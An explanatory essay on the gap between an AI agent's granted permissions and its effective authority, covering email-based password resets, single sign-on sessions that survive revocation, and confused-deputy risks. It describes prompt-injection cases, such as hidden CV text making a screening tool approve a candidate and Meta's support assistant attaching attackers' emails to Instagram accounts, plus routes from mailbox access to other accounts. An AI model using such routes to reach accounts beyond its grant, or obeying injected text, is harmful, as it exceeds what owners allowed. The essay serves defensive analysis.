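# How far a narrow permission reaches: account recovery, single sign-on, delegated tokens and the effective authority of AI agents

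## Permission and effective authority

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to act on someone's behalf, for example by answering mail, booking meetings or moving files. People usually grant access one service at a time, on a screen that names the service and the kind of action. A permission is an action that a system directly lets a given holder perform. The holder's effective authority is wider and covers everything the holder can bring about, whether directly or through other accounts, programs and people that respond to the holder. Computer security researchers have studied the gap between permission and authority since the 1970s, mostly in ordinary programs.

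An assistant with permission to read someone's Gmail may also be able to get into that person's other accounts. Google words the read-only permission as "View your email messages and settings", which accurately describes what Gmail will let the assistant do. But many other services send password-reset messages to the same address and treat whoever can open them as the account's owner. The permission screen mentions only Gmail, not the shop, payroll site or web host that would accept access to the mailbox as proof of identity, and the mailbox's owner may have forgotten some of those accounts. Many people already give assistants more than read-only access. *Agentic Email* (2026), a note on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes assistants that read all of someone's mail, draft replies for approval, send other replies unaided and manage the calendar.

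How much authority the owner has granted depends partly on how other companies set up their own login procedures, which neither the owner nor Google controls.

### Accounts, grants and tokens

An account is a service's record of a user, together with what that user may see and do there. A credential is anything a party presents to get in, such as a password, a one-time code or a key stored on a device. Two-factor authentication requires two proofs of different kinds. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, lists three kinds: something you know, something you have and something you are. A password plus a code from a phone qualifies, but two passwords do not because both are something you know. Account recovery is how a service restores access to someone who cannot log in the usual way.

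Applications once had to ask for a user's password to act on the user's data. The application could then access everything the password protected, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. The OAuth standard replaced this practice. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. Her approval is the grant. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents a specific lifetime and scope, where the scope labels the kinds of action the grant allows. The printing service presents the token to the photo site and never sees the password. Because access tokens expire, the server may also issue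 a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens of the same or narrower scope.

This is a real improvement over sharing a password. A scope limits what the photo site will do for the printing service, but not what anyone else will do for whoever has the photos. With a mailbox, what others will do matters more than what the mail provider will do.

### Why a list of permissions understates authority

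Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguished permission from authority using an example of two users of one computer. Alice has permission to read a system file and to send messages to Bob, who does not have permission to read the file. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob can read the file through her, and neither of them breaks a rule. Bob then has authority to read the file, though he still has no permission to do so. His authority depends on both Alice's permissions and her behaviour. If she stops forwarding the text, he loses that authority even though no permission has changed.

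The mailbox assistant is in Bob's position. It has no permission at the shop, but the shop's recovery procedure has full power over the shop's accounts and responds to anyone who can open the reset message. Any authority the assistant has over the owner's shop account therefore comes from both the Gmail grant and the shop's behaviour, and the shop can change its behaviour while the grant stays the same. Authority that runs through an intermediate account or credential in this way is transitive authority.

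An assistant that can only read email cannot take over an account by itself, because someone must also request the password reset and use the link or code that arrives. An assistant that also has a web browser could do both, and one that can message outsiders could send the link or code to someone else. *Agentic Email* describes a setup that prevents this, in which the agent has read-only access to the mail and no internet connection, and writes its proposed replies to a plain text file for a person to review. This agent has far less effective authority than the other two with the same Gmail permission, but it is also much less useful than an assistant that answers the mail itself.

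Collecting permission lists from every service and reading them together would still miss some people who have access, as Miller and Shapiro's discussion of an earlier proposal shows. Karger and Herbert had suggested giving a security officer who investigates an incident a list of every party permitted to access the compromised object. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a program, Carol, and be able to withdraw it. She gives him a small go-between program that forwards his messages to Carol until she switches it off. Bob can use Carol, but the officer's list for Carol omits him because he reaches Carol only through the go-between. The omission involves no malice or mistake and results from Alice following good practice.

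Saltzer and Schroeder described a related problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a file, they wrote, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make such changes, and so on. Current permission lists flag some steps of this kind. In its reference for Graph, the interface through which applications reach an organisation's Microsoft data, Microsoft warns that permissions for managing credentials let an application act as other entities and use their privileges, and that permissions for granting authorisation let an application give itself more privileges. Microsoft can publish these warnings because the whole chain lies inside its own system, whereas no single system contains a chain that passes through an unrelated shop's reset page.

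An analysis can also overstate authority. Miller and Shapiro complained that for thirty years formal work on security had reasoned from the arrangement of permissions alone, in effect assuming that every program will pass on whatever access it can. That assumption gives a safe upper bound, but it treats Alice's go-between as liable to give Bob permanent access to Carol, which she built it not to do. A service that refuses to reset a password on the strength of an email alone is a similar go-between, and an analysis that ignores its refusal will overestimate what someone with access to the mailbox can do. Actual authority lies somewhere between the permission list and the upper bound, and finding it requires knowing how the intermediary programs behave.

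Recent writing on agents uses the same terms in a somewhat different sense. Wei and Xiong (2026) write in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences," and they want each task to carry an explicit set of allowed effects, such as which records the agent reads, to whom it discloses data and how much it spends. Authority in their sense is something a person decides on in advance, whereas effective authority covers whatever a permission makes possible, so it includes the shop account whether or not anybody meant to include it.

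### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard advice about access is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, makes unintended uses less likely by reducing the ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

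Miller and Shapiro pointed out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. They compare two Unix commands that each copy one file into another. The first, cp, receives the two file names as text. Since the user might type any name, cp must be able to open every file the user can open, so the minimum access it needs is all of the user's file access. With the second, cat, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The result is identical, and cat could do this job with access to only those two files, although in practice Unix runs it with all the user's authority. The access a job requires therefore depends on how the job is designed.

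Like cp, agents tend to get broad access, because nobody knows beforehand which messages or sites a request will involve and it is easier to grant access to all of them. Wei and Xiong add that least privilege requires a known set of needs, while an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not yet chosen. For example, an agent that must write a report from confidential records can analyze them locally or send them to an outside service. Even the minimal permissions for the second plan are excessive, because the first plan would have disclosed nothing.

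A separate danger is that users can misuse a program that has more access than they do. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives an example, which he calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable form, let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

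Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and could not specify which one applied to a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces in this way to use its own authority for a party who lacks it. Hardy found the obvious repairs inadequate because blocking the one file name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would stop users who had a legitimate reason to write there. He also observed that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody else later extended the compiler's access. The same change happens to an assistant that gains a web browser months after it gained a mailbox, even though it handles mail as before.

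*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) restates the confused deputy problem for agents built on language models. Let R be the set of pairs (party, resource) for which access is permitted. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a resource for which (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the example, an employee who is not permitted to open the personnel database asks an assistant for everyone's salary, and the assistant, which is permitted to open it, answers. The definition fits this case well, but it compares only direct permissions. It would miss an agent that reaches a shop account through a reset message, because the pair (agent, shop account) is not in R.

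### Reach, likelihood and steering

What an agent could reach, what it is likely to do, and who else could steer it are separate questions that depend on different facts. Discussions of agent safety often merge them.

An agent's effective authority, or reach, depends on its permissions and on how other systems respond to it. A more capable model may find routes to access that a weaker one would miss, but the routes exist for both. A better-behaved model with the same accounts also has the same reach.

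An agent's likely behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and the task, and researchers study it by running agents and observing them. Good results don't change what an agent can reach, so one that finishes a thousand test tasks without incident can still open everything it could open before. This is why Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, ask evaluators to examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour they observe.

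In the simplest case of steering, a stranger talks to the agent. By June 2026, attackers had taken over more than twenty thousand Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, according to Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*. The assistant performed only operations that Meta had permitted, but it attached new email addresses to accounts at the request of people who did not own them. A separate ownership check should have stopped this but never ran.

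The stranger doesn't have to talk to the agent. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool that reads a CV containing hidden text and obeys the text by approving the candidate. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the system and only writes something it will later process. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the software keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the flaw,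 whereas Hardy's compiler could be redesigned.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the agent's user. Mailboxes are especially exposed to this because anyone who knows the address can put text in them. Permission to read mail therefore gives an agent information but also exposes it to instructions from strangers. *Agentic Email* uses the programmer Simon Willison's phrase "the lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside. A fully connected mail assistant has all three from the start.

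David C advises designers to assume that a successful prompt injection does as much harm as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. On that assumption, the agent's reach determines the maximum damage, and any estimate of that damage has to include the accounts that can be recovered through the mailbox.

### Reading, sending, deleting and changing settings

"Access to email" covers several different grants. Google's list for Gmail separates them as follows.

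| Grant | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Seeing labels and headers | The body of any message |
| Read-only | Seeing messages and settings | Sending or changing anything |
| Send | Sending mail as the user | Reading the mailbox |
| Compose | Managing drafts and sending mail | General reading of the mailbox |
| Modify | Reading, composing and sending | Permanent deletion that bypasses the trash |
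| Full access | All of the above, with permanent deletion | Nothing in the handling of messages |
| Basic settings | Viewing and changing settings and filters | Deciding who else may manage the mail |

Account recovery by email usually requires access to the message body, which normally contains the reset link or code. An agent limited to metadata can see that a reset message arrived but can't use it. Permission to send lets an agent write to people and services in the owner's name and send information out of the account. Permission to delete lets it remove a reset message that would have warned the owner. If the agent changes a filter, the changed filter continues to sort new mail after the agent has finished its task.

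Google also ranks the sensitivity of these grants by the data they expose. Read-only access is in the strictest class, "restricted", while permission to send is in the less strict "sensitive" class. This ranking is reasonable for privacy but gives little guidance on effective authority, which depends on how grants combine and on who trusts the mailbox. The list also has no grant for writing drafts without being able to send them. An assistant that is supposed only to prepare Gmail replies for its owner's approval therefore also has permission to send them, and only its own software prevents it from doing so without approval.

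## Account recovery through email

A website that resets passwords by email treats control of the mailbox as proof of identity, although such control shows only that someone can read the mail. The site often has little other evidence, since it may store only a user's name and email address.

*Email as a Master Key* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2018) attributes the popularity of account recovery through email to its convenience for users and sites. Users look after one mailbox, however many accounts they open. Sites have almost nothing to build and hand most of the responsibility for checking identity to the email provider. An extended version of the study, *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), adds that sending codes by text would mean paying a telecoms company, and that people don't like giving a phone number to a site they barely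 trust. Email providers benefit too, because people need a mailbox before they can register elsewhere.

### What a site checks in a reset

The user enters an email address on the "forgot password" page. If the address belongs to an account, the site sends it a token, either a link or a short code. The user logs in to the mailbox, opens the message and follows the link or enters the code, and the site then accepts a new password.

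The site checks only the token. It can't check who opened the mailbox, because that login took place at another company. The token works equally well for the owner, an assistant with permission to read the mail, or a thief. *Lost & Found* (Rao and Sonkeri, 2025), an audit of recovery at popular websites, calls the process "insecure by design" because the site doesn't control the channel and can't know whether someone else is using it. Its examples of bad practice include tokens that stay valid for a week and tokens that can be reused, so an old message in the mailbox may still open an account.

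### Login and reset as one formula

Most sites have one page for logging in and another for resetting a password, and each can look secure on its own. In *The 2FA Illusion* (2025), Wang, Arora and Reiter devised a notation that combines the two.

X stands for access to the account, and the other letters stand for things a person might present to get it. P is a valid password, E is a code or link sent by email, and S is a code sent by text message or voice call. A is a code from an authenticator app, which generates a new one every minute or so. K is a passkey, a cryptographic key that the user's device stores and typically unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⇐ means "is implied by". An ordinary password login is written X ⇐ P, meaning that a valid password is enough to get access.

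Their worked example is a site whose two-factor login requires a password and a texted code, and which also resets forgotten passwords by text:

X ⇐ P ∧ S

P ⇐ S

Anyone who can receive the texts can reset the password and then has both things needed to log in. Substituting S for P in the first line gives X ⇐ S ∧ S, which is the same as X ⇐ S. Receiving the texts is therefore enough to open an account that appears to need two proofs.

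If the site resets passwords by email instead, the second line becomes P ⇐ E, and the substitution gives X ⇐ E ∧ S. An intruder again doesn't need the password, but still needs both E and S. How much protection two-factor login adds therefore depends on whether the site uses the same factor for the second login step and the password reset.

These examples are short enough to simplify by hand. For sites with many login and reset options, Wang and colleagues used Karnaugh maps, a technique from circuit design. A Karnaugh map is a grid with a cell for every combination of factors. Merging neighbouring cells that give the same result leaves the shortest combinations that open the account.

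A factor is sufficient if it opens the account by itself. It is necessary if nobody can get in without it, written with the arrow reversed, as X ⇒ S. At the site that resets by email, S is necessary but not sufficient. P isn't necessary, even though the login page always requires a password, because a reset supplies a new one. Sufficiency determines how many accounts a person gains by obtaining a factor, so it is the relevant property for effective authority. Necessity determines how many accounts stay safe as long as one factor is safe, and how many the owner would lose along with it.

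In this model, whoever holds E can both read the emailed token and submit it to the site. The results for email therefore apply to a mail assistant with a web browser, but not to one that can only read mail.

### What fifty sites allowed in 2024

Wang and colleagues examined 50 major websites by hand between August and October 2024, ten each in shopping, social media, entertainment and travel, and five each in email and financial services. At each site they logged in, pretended to have forgotten the password and reset it. If the site offered two-factor login, they turned it on and reset the password again. A second researcher repeated all the steps independently.

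Forty-nine of the sites allowed login with a single factor, and 33 offered two-factor login. The table shows the share of each group that someone could access with only the items in the first column.

| Items held | Single-factor login, no reset | Single-factor login, with resets | Two-factor login, no reset | Two-factor login, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 16.3% | 89.8% | 0% | 18.2% |
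| Text messages | 16.3% | 63.3% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Authenticator app | 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 6.1% |
| Passkey | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Phone (texts, app and passkey) | 40.8% | 69.4% | 42.4% | 69.7% |
| Phone and email | 44.9% | 98.0% | 42.4% | 100% |

With single-factor login, access to email was enough to log in to 8 of the 49 sites, which accept an emailed code or link. When Wang and colleagues also counted resets, it was enough for 44. An inventory of login methods would therefore omit email for most of these sites.

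Two-factor login made a large difference. With it turned on, access to the user's email was enough to get into only 6 of the 33 sites that offered it. Eighteen of the 33 would still reset the password by email alone, but all but those 6 also required something at login that the mailbox couldn't supply. The "illusion" in the paper's title refers to the 12 of 33 sites (36.4%) where a single factor other than a passkey was enough even with two-factor login turned on. The most common such factor was a text message. Including passkeys raises the number to 20, but many sites already treat a passkey as two factors, because the device normally checks a fingerprint or PIN before using it.

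Most users probably don't get this protection. Seventeen of the 50 sites didn't offer two-factor login, and only one of the other 33 required it. The 89.8% figure usually applies to an account left on its default settings.

The study excluded risk-based checks, in which a site asks for more proof when a login comes from an unfamiliar device or place, so some of the 44 sites might have stopped a real intruder. It also excluded sessions that are already open, which let a person skip login, and single sign-on, which can connect one account to many others. These last two omissions make the mailbox look less powerful than it is. The researchers also assumed that an intruder already knows personal details such as a date of birth or social security number, and they never contacted customer support.

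The sample is also small. Each of the 33 sites accounts for three percentage points, so redesigning a few reset pages would noticeably change the 18.2% figure. Wang and colleagues chose sites for their prominence and present the results as describing large sites in late 2024, not the whole web.

### Earlier studies

Email resets were already common in 2010, when Bonneau and Preibusch found them at 80% of 150 sites, according to Wang and colleagues. Some of those sites emailed users their forgotten passwords.

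Li and colleagues were able to open and recover accounts at 239 of the 500 most visited websites. Email alone was enough to reset the password at 213 of them, or 89.1%. At 12 of those 213 sites, however, logging in also required a username that the mailbox didn't reveal. To test for risk-based login checks, they logged in from one computer for a week and, three weeks later, from what appeared to be a different machine in another country. Only 14 of the 239 sites reacted. Allowing for both obstacles, they counted 194 sites, or 81.1%, that someone with only the mailbox could enter. The paper's introduction gives the share of sites that rely on email for resets as 92.5%, which doesn't match its own tables. None of the six financial sites in the sample would reset a password by email alone.

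The 2018 study treated two-factor login as a minor obstacle because few people used it, citing an estimate that at most 6.4% of Google users had turned it on in 2015. When the extended study rechecked the same 239 sites in April 2019, 41 had changed, and more sites accepted email alone for recovery than before.

Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, studied account recovery for people who know their password but have lost the second factor. They opened accounts at 71 sites in August and September 2022, turned on two-factor login and waited a week. They then tried to get back in without the second factor or any backup codes, writing to customer support where a site had no automatic procedure. They regained 37 accounts, lost 30 and got no answer about the other four. For 26 of the 37, access to the registered mailbox was all the proof they needed beyond the password.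 At six sites the second factor was a code sent by email, so they still had access to it.

Those 26 accounts are about 37% of the 71. The share regained by any means, including answering questions about the account or waiting several days, was 52.1%. Wang and colleagues, summarising this study, incorrectly give that figure as the share recovered through email access alone.

These percentages measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 89.1% from 2018 counts sites that would reset a password, while the 89.8% from 2024 counts accounts that would open. The 81.1% is closer in meaning to the 2024 figure, but it excludes sites with risk-based checks, and the 2024 study ignored those checks. The samples also differ. Li and colleagues drew on the most visited sites worldwide, Wang and colleagues on leading names in six industries, and Amft and colleagues on a mixture of popular, random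 and hand-picked sites that offered two-factor login. Only Amft and colleagues started with the password and asked human staff for help.

The support requests suggest that 18.2% may be too low for accounts with two-factor login. Wang and colleagues assumed each site's second factor would stay in place, but Amft and colleagues found support staff who would turn it off after an exchange of emails. If a site resets passwords by email and its support staff remove the second factor by email, access to the mailbox is enough to get into an account, even though the automated pages require two proofs. Nobody has measured how many sites do both.

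A site's real recovery rules are also hard to learn without testing them. Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 sites with two-factor login and found that about a quarter had no public information on recovering from a lost factor. At the 71 sites they tested, the documented recovery procedure never perfectly matched their experience. Nine sites let them back in after explicitly warning that they wouldn't. Anyone who estimates an agent's reach from published policies will overestimate it for some accounts and underestimate it for others.

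### Passkeys leave the email route open

Passkeys resist phishing, in which a fake site tricks someone into typing in a credential, and leave users nothing to remember, but users may still need a way to recover their accounts, such as email. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists eliminating the need for credential recovery as a benefit of passkeys. It also lists as a drawback that a passkey tied to one device is lost if the device is lost or breaks, and the owner then needs some form of recovery.

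Adding a passkey to an account also doesn't remove the existing ways in. A site that accepts either a passkey or a password, and resets the password by email, has the formula X ⇐ K ∨ E. In Wang and colleagues' results, all 15 single-factor sites that accepted a passkey could also be accessed through email alone, and no site in the sample relied only on passkeys. Rao and Sonkeri make the broader point that login has moved from passwords to fingerprints and passkeys, while recovery still relies on email and text messages.

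The usual remedy for a lost device is to sync passkeys through Apple, Google or another provider, so that a replacement phone can fetch them. Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *SoK* (2025), a survey of login and recovery methods, explain that these providers encrypt the keys end to end, so the providers can't read them. But syncing makes the security of every synced passkey depend partly on the account that syncs it and on how the owner can recover that account.

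End-to-end encryption can also limit what an email reset achieves. If a service encrypts files with a key that only the user holds, it can't restore them for someone who has only shown control of a mailbox. Blessing and colleagues report that most such services ask users to store a recovery key themselves. But an owner who loses the key may lose years of photographs and documents.

### Requiring a second proof

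The most direct remedy is to require something besides email before resetting a password. In Wang and colleagues' study, 12 of the 33 sites did this when two-factor login was on. Rao and Sonkeri recommend that sites always require two factors for recovery and check both in a single step. They tested 22 popular sites and found at least one security problem at each. Some of the sites asked for a second factor at login but not during recovery.

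Requiring a second proof for password resets matters most when the login code is also sent by email. Anyone who controls the email account can then reset the password and receive the code, so E alone is sufficient. Requiring a texted code for the reset as well changes the result to E ∧ S. A site that asks for an authenticator code at login and resets passwords by email already requires two proofs (X ⇐ E ∧ A), so it doesn't need to change its reset page. It does need to make sure that its support staff won't remove the authenticator on the basis of an email alone.

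NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which mainly cover government services, still allow recovery by email. A service may send a recovery code of at least six digits to an address the user registered earlier, such as an email address. If the service has never verified the user's real-life identity, the user can recover the account with one such code, a code saved earlier, or a code sent to a trusted contact. Better-protected accounts have stricter rules, and at the top level, where the user enrolled in person, recovery requires a biometric comparison with the sample taken at enrolment.

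When a user connects a new device or security key to an account from another device, the service generates a code to link the two. In the same guidelines, NIST forbids sending this code by email because it considers email an insecure channel. Both this code and an emailed recovery code can lead to a new credential on the account. NIST doesn't explain in those rules why it treats the two codes differently, but a person in recovery may have no logged-in device left to display a code.

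### Protecting the reset message

Li and colleagues proposed Secure Email Account Recovery (SEAR), in which the email provider guards the reset message and each site's reset page stays as it is.

1. The site adds a header to the email that marks it as a recovery message, and signs the email with DKIM, an existing standard that lets the receiving provider verify the sender.
2. The email provider checks the signature, keeps the reset link on its own server and puts a substitute link in the message.
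3. The user opens the substitute link, and the provider asks for a second proof, such as a texted code.
4. If the proof is valid, the provider shows the original link, and the reset continues as usual.

The substitution is necessary because mail programs download whole messages, and the provider can't control who reads them after that. Under SEAR, a program with full permission to read the mailbox would find only the substitute link, so it could read mail without being able to reset passwords. Filtering account recovery messages out of an agent's view has a similar aim but doesn't need the sites' cooperation.

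In the extended study's trial on a test server, a recovery message took 8.1% more processor time than an ordinary one. Such messages made up less than 1% of the mail in seven accounts the researchers checked. They left the page for entering the second proof out of the prototype because they considered the technology well established, so the test did not measure how users would cope with it. An automated check of the protocol, which assumed that an intruder has the mailbox password but not the second proof, found no flaw.

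Adoption is a harder problem than processor time. SEAR works only if the site labels its messages and the email provider acts on the labels; otherwise the reset message arrives as it does now. Li and colleagues expected competition for security-conscious users to spread the system, but neither sites nor email providers gain anything from adopting it until the other side does too. Probably only the few very large email providers could break this deadlock. SEAR would also miss any message that a site failed to label, such as a note from support staff asking the owner to confirm a request.

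### Alerts by another channel

An alert doesn't change who can get into an account, so it doesn't affect the formulas. It can help the owner notice an intrusion sooner if it reaches them. Wang and colleagues point out that an intruder who controls the mailbox can delete a warning sent there, and they advise sites not to send alerts through a channel also used for login or recovery.

NIST requires a service to let each user register at least two addresses for notifications, and to send notice of every recovery to all of them except postal addresses. If the only address on file besides a postal one is the address that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter. Amft and colleagues found a weaker arrangement at three sites, which waited 3 to 14 days before turning off two-factor login and meanwhile sent several warnings to the user's main email account. The delay helps only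 if the owner sees the warnings, and an intruder with access to that account can delete them.

Rao and Sonkeri add that a successful recovery should end every session already open on the account. This locks out an intruder who was logged in before the owner recovered the account. It also helps when an intruder carried out the recovery, because an owner who suddenly has to log in again is more likely to notice that something has happened.

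### The cost of lockouts

Stricter recovery also locks out account owners. Blessing and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable, because whatever makes recovery easier for the user also makes it easier for an attacker. If a site uses the formula X ⇐ E ∧ S, an owner who loses their phone number is locked out until the site makes an exception, which an intruder may then try to exploit.

Amft and colleagues failed to recover 30 accounts. Ten sites refused to make any exception to their rules. Thirteen wanted documents such as a government ID or a bank receipt, which the researchers declined to send. At others they couldn't reach anyone, in some cases because only paying customers could contact support. Sites seldom warn users at sign-up that they may later need an ID, and a person whose bag has been stolen may have lost their phone and their ID together. IDPro, an association of digital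 identity professionals, gives Reddit as an example of a site that accepts that users who lose their password, second factor and backup codes will lose their account for good.

Sites can prevent some lockouts by preparing users in advance. NIST tells services to encourage people to set up at least two separate means of login, so that losing one doesn't make recovery necessary. It also recommends that services which support saved recovery codes issue one at enrolment, for the user to print or write down and keep offline. A program that reads the mailbox can't read a code on paper. But the code protects the account only if the site requires it for recovery, and most of the sites in Amft and colleagues' study didn't. Sites had issued backup codes for 39 of the 71 accounts, but only ten sites mentioned the recovery method that the researchers had set up, and one of those turned off two-factor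 login when told that the codes were also lost.

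## Single sign-on and linked accounts

Many sites that reset passwords by email also offer a button for logging in with Google, Apple or Facebook. This is single sign-on, which lets a person log in to many services through one account. Wang and colleagues left it out of their counts. The company that runs the account and confirms the user's identity is the identity provider, and a service that accepts this confirmation is a relying party. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *OrionLink* that more than 45,000 of the million most popular websites rely on the major identity providers.

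### A login step by step

Most single sign-on on the web uses OpenID Connect, an identity layer on top of OAuth (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023, *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2*). *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) describes its most common form, which would work as follows at a shop.

1. The user clicks the login button. The shop redirects the browser to the identity provider with a request that identifies the shop, gives a return address and lists the information the shop wants.
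2. The identity provider checks whether the browser already has a session there. The evidence is a cookie, a piece of data that the browser stores and sends back on each visit. Without one, the provider asks the user to log in. With one, it may not ask for anything.
3. The provider asks the user to approve sharing the information, unless the user has approved it before.
4. The provider sends the browser back to the shop with a short code. The shop's server exchanges the code directly with the provider for an ID token, a signed statement that identifies the user, the provider and the relying party it is meant for.
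5. The shop checks the token, finds or creates the user's account, and sets a cookie of its own.

If the user is already logged in at the provider and has approved the shop before, all this can happen without a password prompt or a request for approval. NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs*, part of its July 2025 guidelines on federated login, allows providers to remember an approval but requires them to tell the user and let the user withdraw it.

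After step 5, the shop no longer needs the identity provider. The shop's own cookie keeps the browser logged in until the cookie expires or the shop cancels it, even if the user logs out of the provider.

### Mailbox, session and account

An assistant's permission to read Gmail and a "log in with Google" button both use OAuth and may involve the same Google account, but they give access to different things. The table compares a mailbox grant, a browser session at the identity provider, and full control of the identity provider account.

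| Access | What it opens | What it doesn't open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read the mailbox | Messages, including reset links and login codes from other services | Single sign-on |
| Logged-in browser session at the identity provider | Relying parties, usually without a password | Anything for which the provider or relying party asks for the password again |
| Control of the identity provider account | Everything a session opens, plus new sessions on other devices and changes to the password and recovery settings | Services that neither accept this provider nor depend on an account that does |

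A mailbox grant gives the assistant an access token for Gmail, not the login session at the identity provider that is checked for in step 2. The owner may also have used Google to log in to the assistant itself, but the ID token from that login lists the assistant as its intended recipient, so a shop that checks tokens properly would reject it.

Access to the mailbox can still give access to some of the same accounts. Of the 29 websites that Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested, 27 supported passwords as well as single sign-on. If such a site resets passwords by email, someone with access to the mailbox may be able to enter an account whose owner has only ever signed in through Facebook. In the last section's notation, the formula for such an account is X ⇐ I ∨ E, where I is a session at the identity provider. The mailbox may even give access to an identity provider account at another company,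 if that company resets passwords by email.

A browser session with an identity provider gives direct access to relying parties, and an agent that works in its owner's browser may inherit that session. The session doesn't give full control, because some actions require the password. In the 2018 study, someone with only a Facebook session could see a user's bookings and trips on the travel site Kayak, but needed the Facebook password to reach payment information or email settings. This limit holds only if the provider enforces it. The researchers also found a flaw in Facebook's verification process that let someone with only a session reset the password and take control of the account.

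### How far one provider account reached in 2018

In the first large survey of single sign-on, Ghasemisharif and colleagues crawled a September 2017 list of the million most popular websites, looking for login buttons from 65 identity providers. Of the 912,206 sites they could process, 57,555 (6.3%) supported single sign-on. Among the 100,000 most popular sites, the share was 10.8%. Facebook was the most common provider, at 4.62% of sites, followed by Google at 2.75%. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound because their crawler missed unusual login designs and providers not on its list. The figure of 45,000 sites in *OrionLink* covers only the major providers and comes from a different ranking, so it doesn't show a decline since then.

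Of the identity providers, 52% also let users log in through another identity provider, which creates chains. Among the top 100,000 sites, a Facebook account could be used to open accounts directly at 7,287 and indirectly at another 226, by first opening an account at a second provider. These chains make authority transitive across the ecosystem, but the figures cover what sites support, not what any one person has connected. The researchers had no data on how often people build such chains.

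The researchers then tested 95 services that accept Facebook logins (29 websites and 66 iPhone apps). At each one, they created an account through Facebook, used it normally, and then tried to enter it as an intruder who had copied the Facebook session but didn't know the password. Only three services required a fresh Facebook login, and the researchers found a way around one of those. At most of the others, the intruder could do everything the owner could. On Uber, for example, the intruder could see past rides, follow the owner's trips in real time and tip a driver. None of the 95 services notified the owner of other sessions, and only ten had a page that listed them.

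*Identity Broker Analysis* found that 25% of websites with single sign-on use a broker, a company that connects a site to many identity providers. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* explains that a broker acts as a relying party towards the provider and as a provider towards the site. An attacker who compromises the broker can therefore get users' data without attacking the site or the provider. Fang and colleagues propose encrypting the data so that the broker can pass it on without reading it. Logins through their prototype took about 2.1 seconds, compared with about half a second for an ordinary brokered login.

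### What survives after the owner regains the account

After discovering the intrusion and recovering the Facebook account, the owner might log out of Facebook or the relying party, change either password, withdraw the relying party's access to Facebook, or end open sessions at the relying party. Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested each of these steps separately.

At the ten services with a page for managing sessions, the owner could lock the intruder out by changing the Facebook password and ending all sessions on both Facebook and the service. At 14 others, some other step reduced or ended the intruder's access. At the remaining 71 services (74.7%), none of the steps removed the intruder.

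Cutting the connection to Facebook only prevents new logins, because the relying party sets its own cookie in step 5 of the login and accepts it until it expires. At 22 of the 29 websites, an intruder who entered through single sign-on could also set up lasting access with their own email address and password, while the owner continued to log in through Facebook as usual. Five of the websites also let the intruder link a second Facebook account to the owner's account without warning the owner.

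These tests were done by hand on a small number of services. *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws in Single Sign-On* (Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, 2022) describes a system that automatically registers accounts, logs in through Facebook, withdraws access and checks the result. Starting from the top 100,000 sites on another list, the system logged in at 1,900. Only 0.8% of relying parties fully enforced a fresh Facebook login, so a copied session was still enough to log in at almost all of them.

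Researchers tested revocation on 470 sites where their system could reliably tell whether it was logged in. They removed each site's access from within Facebook and then tried the site's old cookies. At first 68 sites appeared to have logged the user out, but a comparison group showed that the cookies at 60 of them had expired on their own. Only 8 sites, or 1.7%, had responded to the revocation. Ten days later, 318 of the 470 still accepted the old cookies.

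The researchers repeated the test by hand on 50 sites that also accept Google logins and 50 that also accept Apple logins. The results matched those for Facebook, which suggests that the weakness lies mostly with the relying parties. For the same reason, an agent that has logged in to other services through the identity provider will probably stay logged in after the owner tries to withdraw its access by removing those services from the provider's list.

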